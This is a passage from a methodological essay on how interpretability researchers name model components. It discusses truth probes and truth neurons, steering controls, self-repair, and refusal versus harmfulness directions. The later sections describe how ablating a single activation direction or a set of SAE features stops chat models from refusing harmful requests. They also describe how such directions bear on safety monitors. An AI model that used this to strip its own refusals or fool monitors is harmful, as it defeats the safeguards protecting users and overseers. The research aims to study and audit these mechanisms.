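To reduce the leak, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pair that contributed most to the pattern, refitted the classifier, and repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. They then put back every pair they could without restoring the leak. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them is 52.2 percent. When they retrained the Llama probe on this cleaned set, its accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0 percent. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs did not help, so the improvement came from the cleaning, not the smaller set. Five of the nine probes improved by more than chance would explain.

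The cleaned set is a better default than the full one, but it keeps only 1 of the 10 pairs about politics and 3 of the 16 about nutrition, so it covers a different mix of topics. The cleaning also dealt with only six features. The Llama probe still scored slightly below 50 percent on the reversed pairs, which suggests that some of the style signal remains.

### Counting the answers that commit to nothing

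The "no comment" problem from the invented benchmark also appears in TruthfulQA, a real benchmark, when models generate free-form answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, were among the first to steer a model toward truthfulness. They trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The best probe classified 83.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers as the model generated each token. On Alpaca, a related model, this raised the truthfulness score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

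TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and for some questions it is the reference answer, so a model could get a perfect truth score by giving this reply to every question. The benchmark's main metric therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Li, Patel and colleagues use this metric to guard against blanket evasion.

They are also careful about the name. They define truthfulness for their purposes by the benchmark, stress that TruthfulQA doesn't cover everything "truth" can mean, and say they aim to avoid common misconceptions. They also don't claim to understand what the edit does to the model's internal representations.

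Later researchers adopted the method, and the short name came with it. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, write of heads "strongly related to the truthfulness". Their method watches the probes while the model writes. If the probes indicate that the answer is going wrong, the method goes back ten tokens and has the model write them again with steering. They compared it with earlier methods on the chat model LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with two other language models marking the answers:

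| Edit | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Steering with backtracking | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Adding an average difference (CAA) | 71.6 | 83.8 | 60.0 |

Every edit raised the share of truthful answers (the first column), but CAA raised it by only 5 points, while its share of uninformative answers rose from almost none to 16 percent. The product of its truthful and informative shares is lower than the unedited model's. Two other methods in the comparison show the same pattern.

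The results for the top two methods are harder to interpret, because you can't tell from the product how many answers were both truthful and informative. But the separate percentages set limits. With backtracking, 6.1 percent of the answers were untruthful and 14.2 percent were uninformative. Even if no answer had both faults, 79.7 percent were truthful and informative. Without the edit, the figure was at most 66.8 percent. So at least 13 points of the 27-point gain in truthfulness came from informative answers, and at most 14 came from evasive ones. By the same calculation, at least 8 points of Inference-Time Intervention's 28-point gain came from informative answers, so evasion could account for up to 70 percent of it.

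Unlike the invented edit, the backtracking method also made the model's informative answers truthful more often. At least 93 percent of them were truthful with the method, compared with about 67 percent without it. This is good evidence that the method did more than make the model evasive.

The name isn't settled, because the edit may raise the score by making the model deny claims more often. Answers like "No, that is a myth" are informative and, on this benchmark, usually true. Testing this explanation would require counting denials before and after the edit, and trying the edit on questions whose true answer is "yes".

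Scoring the answers also adds some uncertainty. When Li, Patel and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human ratings, it slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

### Thirty-seven neurons and two letters

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that language models contain individual neurons that encode truthfulness regardless of the subject.

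They used the redesigned version of TruthfulQA, labeled the two answers A and B in random order, and told the model to reply with only the letter. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of each letter with a technique called integrated gradients. It moves the neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline value to its actual value and adds up the effect on the letter's probability. For each neuron they computed

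D = contribution to the correct letter − contribution to the incorrect letter.

A "truth neuron" is one whose average D is reliably above zero and which ranks among the most influential neurons on at least 40 percent of the questions. The researchers set all of a model's truth neurons to zero and ran the benchmark again. For comparison, they also zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

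| Model | Neurons zeroed | Accuracy before (%) | Random neurons zeroed (%) | "Truth neurons" zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is striking. Zeroing 37 neurons cost it 19 points, while zeroing 37 random ones changed almost nothing.

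Li, Cao and colleagues also took precautions that many studies lack. They shuffled the options, so a neuron that just makes the model more likely to answer A would have no advantage. They selected neurons on one half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half, so a neuron that did well by luck on the first half would probably fail on the second. They don't say whether the accuracies in the table come only from held-out questions.

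The size of the drops is less informative because the team tuned the neuron selection by hand. For each model, they adjusted the threshold for how influential a neuron must be until zeroing the selected neurons made a noticeable difference without stopping the model from following instructions. This tuning, which the random neurons did not get, made some drop in the last column almost certain.

The bigger problem is that every test in the study required the model to answer with a letter. This includes the additional tests on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions the team turned into pairs of answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The study therefore leaves a rival name untested, "option-choosing neurons". Such neurons would help turn a choice the model has already made into the matching letter, whatever the choice was about.

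The team's method for selecting neurons can't rule this out either. They kept only questions the model answered correctly, reasoning that a wrong answer would provide no information about how the model handles truth. But on those questions, the correct letter is always the one the model is about to choose, so a neuron that strengthens whichever letter is ahead would get a positive D, just like a neuron that detects which answer is true. Shuffling the options doesn't distinguish these two kinds of neuron, because the model's choice moves with the correct answer.

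Li, Cao and colleagues report that zeroing the neurons affected most question categories about equally, and take this as a sign that the neurons encode truth in general. We would expect the same result if the rival name were right, since a neuron that handles letters should matter equally for questions about law and nutrition.

OLMo-2-7B provides some evidence for the rival name. Before any edit, it scored 50.8 percent on TruthfulQA, about what guessing would give, so its score had little room to fall. Yet zeroing its 655 "truth neurons" cut its MMLU score from 50.8 to 28.1 percent, the largest drop in the study and close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. But Mistral-Nemo's MMLU score barely moved and Qwen's rose slightly, so neither name fits all six models well.

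Llama-3.1-8B's score of 43.3 percent might seem to count against the rival explanation. A model that can no longer turn its choice into a letter should guess and score about 50 percent. A score clearly below 50 suggests that the model now tends to choose the misconception, as it might if it had lost something that suppresses misconceptions.

Whether this argument works depends on what happened to replies that were neither A nor B. The team scored TriviaQA by comparing the probabilities of the two options, and under that rule every question gets a valid answer. They don't say how they scored TruthfulQA. If they counted invalid replies as wrong, there are at least two other ways to arrive at 43.3:

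- The model gives an invalid reply 13 percent of the time and guesses on the rest, since 0.87 × 50 is about 43.
- The model gives an invalid reply 30 percent of the time and is otherwise as accurate as before, since 0.70 × 62 is also about 43.

In the second case, the edit would not have affected truthfulness. Counting the invalid replies would show which explanation is right. On TriviaQA, where the scoring rule excludes invalid replies, no model scored below 49.9 percent. That is weak evidence, because the false answers there are not popular misconceptions, so there is no particular reason to expect a model to choose them more often than the true ones.

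The other missing experiments would fill the remaining cells of the two-by-two table of subjects and formats. The name "truth neurons" would be much easier to defend if zeroing the 37 neurons also made the model's free answers less truthful but left it able to pick letters for questions about other subjects.

### Finding out how much of a gain is format

Invalid replies can push a score far below chance. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) look for SAE features whose activation correlates with correct answers, take the best one from each layer, and steer with all of them together. As a check, they shuffled the record of which answers were correct and ran the procedure again. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, then scored 6.2 percent on MMLU. With the same kind of edit, it scored 28.6 percent when it was allowed to output only A, B, C or D. The model was mostly failing to give a letter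 in the first test, though someone who saw only the 6.2 percent might think it had learned to avoid correct answers.

With the real record of correct answers, the method improved the MMLU score. Cho and colleagues asked whether the improvement came from better knowledge or just from better formatting, because the unedited Gemma often replied with something other than the four letters. They compared the steered model with an unsteered one that could output only the letters:

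| Gemma-2 2B on MMLU, one run | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unsteered, any output allowed | 52.2 |
| Unsteered, only A to D allowed | 55.4 |
| Steered, any output allowed | 56.3 |

The paper concludes that steering does more than correct the format, because the steered model scored 56.3 percent and the unsteered model with restricted output scored 55.4. But restricting the output recovers 3.2 of the 4.1 points without any steering. The remaining 0.9 is doubtful because the 56.3 came from a good run. Over five runs, the steered model averaged 55.5 percent, practically the same as the unsteered model's 55.4.

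The fairest comparison would restrict the output of both models. Cho and colleagues report this comparison for MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Steering raised accuracy from 14.0 to 17.6 percent when any output was allowed, but only from 30.3 to 31.0 percent when the output was restricted to the option letters. Most of the gain disappears when the model can't make formatting errors.

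In a second test, on the features themselves, they dropped every feature whose label mentioned punctuation, code or other structure, and steered with the 14 whose labels were about subjects such as medicine or chemistry. The model scored 55.1 percent on MMLU, keeping 89 percent of the full gain. They take this as evidence that the gain is not mainly about format. But 55.1 percent is no better than the 55.4 percent the unsteered model reaches when it can output only letters. Also, SAE labels reflect only when a feature is active, so a feature with a medical label may still make a letter more likely when it is added to the activations.

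The rest of the paper fits the format explanation. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues write that the features selected for MMLU concern structured output and largely stopped Gemma from answering outside the options. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the MMLU score by only 0.3 points. Someone naming these features after the exam would call them knowledge features, but the paper describes many of them as structured-output features. The paper's name is better, in large part because of the test with restricted output.

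### Testing truth directions without letters

A team can also avoid the problem of letters by measuring the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* for several directions that could each plausibly be called a "truth" direction.

Ying and colleagues started from conflicting findings about whether a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement also works on other kinds. They assembled statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes were hardly better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on all the data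 together detected every kind, including the sycophantic lies.

They conclude that a model has truth directions with many degrees of generality, and they developed a way to separate these directions. They train a probe on all the kinds of truth together, remove its direction from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. Each round yields another general direction. After removing these general directions, they train probes on one kind of truth at a time. The resulting directions mostly work only for that kind and perform close to chance on the others.

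The general direction would seem to have the best claim to the name "truth direction", because it separates true from false across the widest range of material. Ying and colleagues tested whether it also affects what the model prefers to answer. They took 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of a benchmark called SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question q, with correct answer a⁺ and wrong answer a⁻, they computed

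diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q),

and measured how much this difference changed when they steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction.

Steering along the general direction changed the difference by −0.07 on average, slightly weakening the model's preference for the correct answer. Most of the 14 specific directions helped, and the average across all 14 was +0.05. These effects are small. If the correct answer was originally ten times as probable as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it about 10.5 times as probable, and −0.07 makes it about 9.3 times. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and say that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. They don't report steering along random directions, so it is unclear how much of the +0.05 any edit of the same size would produce.

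The general direction made both the right and wrong answers more probable, especially the wrong one. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. An accuracy score alone would not have shown either effect.

The general direction may still be related to truth despite the negative result. SimpleQA tests knowledge of facts, which favors directions derived from factual statements. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, useful for detecting falsehoods but not part of how the model produces its answers. On the ladder of claims, they have good evidence that the general direction is associated with many kinds of truth, and evidence against the kind of control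 most readers would expect from a "truth direction".

### A short audit

Four checks would have caught most of the problems in these studies. Each keeps the edit the same and changes only the questions, the format or the scoring.

1. **Hide the questions.** Train a simple classifier on the answers alone, and keep the answers to each question together when dividing the data. If it does better than guessing, find out which cue it uses and repeat the edit on questions where that cue points to the wrong answer.

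2. **Sort the replies before scoring them.** Count the true answers, the false answers, the replies that commit to nothing and the replies that break the format, both with and without the edit. Then compare the share of true answers among those that commit to something.

3. **Ask the same questions in a second format.** If the first test used letters, have the model answer in its own words or compare the probabilities of the full answers. The effect of a truth component should survive the change, though it may be a different size.

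4. **Keep the format and change the subject.** Give the model the same instructions and the same letters, but ask for something that doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, such as which of two sentences contains more commas. The unedited model should get these questions right about as often as the truth questions, because a very easy task can hide damage. If the edit lowers both scores equally, the team has probably found something that the format requires.

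## Comparing the component with edits chosen at random

After the audit, which tries the same edit on different questions, the next step is to hold the questions fixed and try different edits. Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations will change some of its answers, and some of the new answers will be better by chance. If editing randomly chosen components moves the score about as much as editing the named one, the experiment gives no reason to attach the name to that component.

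### Choosing a fair control

A control edit is an edit of the same size to a component that researchers have no reason to name after the behavior. Researchers can also test whether editing the named component changes results on tasks that it should not affect.

| Control | Rival explanation that it tests | Why it may be too easy to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Steer along random directions, adding vectors of the same length | Any push this large moves the score | Normal activations hardly vary along most random directions |
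| Ablate the same number of random neurons in the same layers | Losing this many neurons moves the score | Most neurons contribute little to any one answer |
| Edit other features that are about as active on the same questions | Any busy feature would do | A feature can be active without influencing the answer |
| Apply the named edit to unrelated tasks | The edit damages the model in general | Some tasks survive damage that ruins others |

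When steering, researchers can easily match the size of a random edit to the original because they choose the length of the added vector. Matching sizes is harder with ablation. Suppose an activation vector has 4,000 numbers and a length of 100. It typically extends about 1.6 along a random direction (100 divided by the square root of 4,000), but might extend 20 along a direction found by comparing averages. Ablating the random direction is then a far smaller edit, so it would be surprising if it had as large an effect.

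One remedy is to shuffle the labels. A team that found its direction by comparing true and false statements can randomly reassign the labels, compute the difference again and rescale it to the original length. The new direction comes from the same activations, but there is no reason to name it after truth. Random neurons also need to match the selected ones in more than number. In the truth-neuron study, the two groups were the same size, but the selected neurons were by design among the most influential.

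Comparisons with unrelated tasks can mislead because some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 99 percent of the time, and an edit lowers this to 96 percent. Accuracy on the whole calculation falls from about 90 percent to 66 percent. On a one-step spelling task, the same drop in per-step accuracy lowers the score by only 3 points. The team might name the component after arithmetic, even though the edit made the model slightly worse at every step of both tasks. To check, the team could strengthen random edits until they lower arithmetic accuracy by 24 points, then measure spelling. If spelling accuracy again falls by about 3 points, the original edit is no more specific to arithmetic than a random one.

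### The best of a hundred useless edits

Researchers rarely test only one edit. Trying 20 layers at 5 strengths already makes 100. Suppose that all 100 are useless, so the model's true accuracy is 60 percent whichever one the team applies. On 100 questions, the measured score still varies by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of this variation) of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. A single useless edit scores 70 or more only about 2 percent of the time. But the best of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winning edit appears to raise accuracy by 12 points. With 10,000 candidates, which is a small SAE, the winner would appear to add about 19.

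These figures apply when the errors are independent, as they would be if each edit were tested on new questions. In practice, teams use the same 100 questions for every edit, which removes much of the noise because an unusually hard set lowers every score, including the unedited model's. Only questions whose answers the edit changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, affect the comparison.

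If a useless edit changes the outcome on 10 questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, gains and losses typically differ by about 3 questions (the square root of 10). The best of 100 such edits then looks 7 or 8 points better instead of 12. If the edits tend to affect the same borderline questions, their errors rise and fall together, and the best edit stands out even less.

But the winning edit still stands out, because the search picked the one whose changes happened to fall on the right questions. Testing it again on the same questions would give the same inflated result, while its expected advantage on new questions is zero. The team therefore has to set some questions aside before the search and use them only to test the winner. With 1,000 held-out questions and the same rate of changed answers, the typical error is about 1 point.

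Random edits should get the same search as the named direction. Comparing the best of 100 candidates with one random direction is unfair, even if both are tested on the same questions. If the team tuned the layer and strength for the named direction, it should do the same for each random direction, then compare the best version of each on the held-out set.

### Networks that have learned nothing

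In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity predicted the emotional scenes. Méloux and colleagues (2025) retell this story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and report a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They gave the model random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and found activity in its layers that correlated with whether a review was positive.

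This first salmon is easy to get rid of. At the usual threshold, about one useless test in twenty succeeds by luck, and a standard correction for multiple tests deals with that. Probes are a harder case. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on the real BERT to tell positive from negative sentences, and at every layer the probes did far better than guessing. Then they trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They compared the two with the formula

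p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them did at least as well as the real model. No layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers were. A random network does not erase its input, so a probe can still find much of what was already there in the words.

The formula also works for control edits. If 3 of 100 random directions move the score at least as far as the named one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least 20 random directions, and 20 are enough only if none of them moves the score as far as the named direction does.

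Real structure can pass a test like this. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They kept the model's learned token vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers accounted for about 38 percent. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. A team could fairly say that the model's layers add geographical information, though much of it was already in the token vectors.

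SAE features do less well on this kind of test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues had another language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored how well each label predicted its feature's activation. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from trained and random models scored about the same.

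Scores fell to nearly chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Apparently an SAE can produce easily described features as long as the network keeps words recognizable. One feature from a randomized model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description was about people or entities "having authority over something".

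Heap and colleagues found a difference between SAE features in trained and random models that the usual score barely reflected. They measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but this did not happen in the random models. So they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

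A randomized model cannot serve as a control for steering, because its answers are nonsense to begin with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by keeping the language model intact and randomizing parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the part of the SAE that decides when a feature is active. In a third, the directions could move during training, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. They ran the comparison mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

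| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features pick out concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well features work for targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for naming, because a successful targeted edit is often the best evidence for a feature's name, and SAEs with random parts made such edits just as well.

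The SAEs with "random parts" could still learn, though. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large toward something useful is a lot of learning, because in a space of thousands of dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The other two versions left half of the SAE free to adapt. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good scores don't guarantee a good dictionary of features, but weaker evidence that arbitrary features would be enough to get those scores.

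### Edits that work backward

A direction can beat every random control on average and still do the opposite of what its name suggests on many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of steering on individual prompts. They tested CAA, which steers with a difference between averages, on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Most of the datasets concern a trait or attitude, and each question offers two answers, one of which displays it.

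Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths, some negative, and measured the gap between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities). If steering works on a question, the gap moves steadily toward the trait as the strength increases. On several datasets, the gap moved the other way for almost half the questions.

Part of the explanation was the position of the answer. Tan and colleagues had shuffled which letter went with the trait so that the direction would not simply mean "A" or "B", but this didn't fully work. Steering was more effective on one dataset when the trait's answer was B, and on another when it was A. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer toward "Yes". The size of the change therefore depended on which answer went with the trait. A before-and-after comparison would not cancel this effect, as it would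 a preference for one letter that the model had before the edit.

In a dataset with shuffled answer order, an edit that only made the letter A more likely would move the model toward the trait on half the questions and away from it on the other half. A direction that works backward on nearly half the questions therefore fails almost as often as an edit unrelated to the trait.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed this up on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3 percent on the best dataset to 50 percent on the worst. They also built the directions from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven kinds raised the average and performed similarly. But directions for the same trait could be very different,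 with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This makes it hard to speak of a single direction for a trait.

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that a researcher can check before steering. Each pair of answers gives its own difference in activations, and steering works worse when these differences point in many directions, because their average then represents few of them. Steering is also unreliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap along the steering direction.

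In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which appeared online in 2026, Braun (2025) argues that the underlying problem is the use of a straight line, which may be too simple to capture how a model represents some traits. The thesis uses the same model and datasets, so it is not an independent replication. Llama 2 is also an old model by now, and all these questions were multiple choice, so the results don't establish how often steering works backward in free text on current models.

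Reporting the spread takes almost no extra work. Alongside the average effect, a team can give the share of prompts whose score moved the expected way, the same share for random directions, and both shares separately for each answer position.

### Specific and still misnamed

In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors were necessary for all three games, so a transistor picked at random has at least a 44 percent chance of being necessary for Donkey Kong. If someone found one such transistor and named it after the game, disabling a few others at random would undermine the name by showing that some of them are necessary for the game too.

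At most 385 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, since the rest of the chip's transistors stopped either every game or none. The other two games serve as unrelated tasks that the edit leaves intact. The simulation is deterministic, so running it again gives the same result. A "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass every control in the table above, but the name would still be wrong, because the transistor only carries out an elementary operation that the game happens to need.

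Jonas and Kording expect such a pattern not to carry over to other games. Testing a fourth game might therefore show that the name is wrong, but only if that game needed the same operation. A control can establish that a component matters more for one test than for others. Researchers have to compare the name with a specific alternative to find out what the component contributes, and random edits don't supply that alternative.

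### When ablation changes nothing

Controls can also make an accurate name look wrong. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, an input is either 0 or 1, two parts each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting one part to 0 leaves the output correct, because the other still carries the input. Testing the parts one at a time would therefore suggest that neither does anything, even though disabling both would show that the output depends on them.

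Language models have this kind of redundancy, and their later layers also change what they do after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer than before, and late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, reduced it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

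Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing with single attention heads on ordinary text, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so its prediction improved when the head was ablated.

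Later components can offset part of an ablation even if none of them is a backup that activates only after a failure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron reacts to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Researchers ablated three heads that copy a name to the output, and *Copy Suppression* attributes 39 percent of the repair to two later heads of a type that normally works against such copying.

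Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by less and the remaining components' outputs affect the logits more. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this explains up to 30 percent of self-repair. The effect also depends on the type of ablation, since setting a head's output to zero can change the length more than replacing it with the head's output on another text. The named head and its controls should therefore be ablated the same way.

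A small effect is therefore weak evidence against a name. Comparing the component with random heads may even understate how much they differ, since removing a head that contributed nothing leaves nothing to repair. But repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in the measured effect will seldom hide the most important ones, though borderline components are more likely to be misjudged.

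Self-repair can also become an excuse, because a team can invoke it whenever an ablation has less effect than expected, but the team can test this explanation. If self-repair occurred, the head's direct effect should be substantial before the ablation, and particular later parts of the model should contribute more, or suppress less, afterwards. If the team can identify those parts, it can hold them at their original values while ablating the head, and the missing effect should appear. It should then repeat the test with random heads, because holding parts of a model fixed is also an edit.

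## Separating two names that predict the same score: refusal and harmfulness

Random edits can show that a component matters for a score, but several names may fit that result equally well. The next step is to find a task on which those names predict opposite results. For example, everything researchers first knew about the refusal direction also fit the name "harmfulness direction".

### One direction, two names

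In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction "mediates" refusal in each of 13 open chat models. To find it, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones at each layer and token position, then kept the resulting direction that worked best on a separate set of requests.

The requests that chat models refuse are mostly harmful, so the subtraction picks up both refusal and harm. Adding the direction produces refusals and removing it prevents them, but these edits don't separate the two either. Suppose that inside a model, a signal that the request is harmful triggers a signal to decline, which triggers the words "I'm sorry, but". Switching on either signal would produce a refusal, and switching off either would prevent one. So the edits are evidence that the direction acts somewhere in this chain, but they don't show where.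 Arditi and colleagues called it the refusal direction for convenience, and allowed that it might stand for harm or danger, or might not match any concept that people have a word for.

Researchers have since used both names, sometimes in the same paper. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues mostly write about refusal directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), but call the same difference between averages "the harmfulness direction" when explaining how it affects a model.

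The choice of name matters to anyone building a monitor. If a model answers a harmful request by mistake, activation along a harmfulness direction should still be high, so the monitor can raise an alarm. Activation along a refusal direction would be low because the model isn't refusing.

### Requests that a model gets wrong

Models sometimes answer a harmful request and sometimes refuse a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the activations for each kind of mistake fell into.

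At the last token of the user's request, the mistakes clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still lay near other harmful requests. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. At the last of these, the mistakes clustered by whether the model refused, so the same harmful request lay near the harmless requests that the model answered.

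Zhao and colleagues point out that clustering alone can't rule out another explanation, which is that the later clusters reflect how harmful the model judges each request to be. A model that mistook a harmful request for a harmless one would both answer it and place it among the harmless ones.

They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt. On Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse it, so anyone who looked only at the refusal rate would have given both the same name.

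### The reply-inversion task

In an ordinary conversation, the expected reply to a harmful request is "Sorry", and the expected reply to a harmless one is something like "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues designed a task that reverses this. They tell the model what a user wants, ask whether the request could cause harm, and instruct it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. On this task, a harmfulness direction should push the reply toward "Certainly" and a refusal direction toward "No".

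The presentation slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| What the user wants | Without an edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (after adding it) | "No" (after adding it) |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (after subtracting it) | "No" (after adding it) |

The cake question is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the model says "No" without any edit, so an edit that did nothing would produce the same answer. The bomb question is more informative. If adding the refusal direction made requests register as more harmful, the reply would stay "Certainly", but it changes to "No".

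The two tasks together also rule out "agreement" as a name for the harmfulness direction. A direction that made agreeable words more likely would also turn "No" into "Certainly", but it should make the model more willing to go along with ordinary requests, and the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse them. Both tasks are needed because the result of each one alone fits two names.

Other names remain possible, such as "danger", "illegality" or "something odd about this request". Changing the question the model answers about the request would test some of them. A harmfulness direction should push the reply toward "No" if the question is whether the request is safe, but make little difference if the question is whether the request concerns food.

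### What "No" means

The name "refusal direction" also has a problem, which a reader raised in the comments on a forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In the reply-inversion task, "No" is an answer meaning that the request could not cause harm, which is true of the cake request and false of the bomb request. A model that was refusing would decline to answer the question.

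One of the paper's authors agreed that the "refusal rate" in this experiment is the rate of "No", and called the name "mainly a functional description". The direction seems to make the model produce words it has learned to use when refusing, but those words may not always amount to declining. The author expected that a model free to word its reply would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

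"Refusal-word direction" would therefore fit the evidence better than "refusal direction". "Denial direction", the rival name that came up for edits that raise TruthfulQA scores, might also fit better. A question such as whether Paris is in Spain could help separate these names, because answering "No" would not be a refusal, but a denial direction should still make that answer more likely.

The distinction between refusing and sounding like a refusal also affects scores on ordinary requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) examines two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B declines: harmful requests and prompts about the model itself. Ablating one set of SAE features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent, while refusals of prompts about the model stayed at 100 percent. Ablating another set lowered refusals of prompts about the model to 35 percent and refusals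 of harmful requests only to 95 percent. Ablating random features changed neither rate.

This looks like two separate refusal mechanisms. But the scoring rule searched for typical phrases, and counted polite deflections as refusals too. When a language model judged the replies about the model itself, the picture changed:

| Replies to prompts about the model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
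| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |
| "Refusal" by phrase matching | 100% | 35% |

Refusals fell by 65 points on the phrase count, but the judge found that nine in ten replies still avoided the question. The replies had changed mostly in tone, so the paper describes the effect as a shift in register (style of speech) rather than a loss of refusal.

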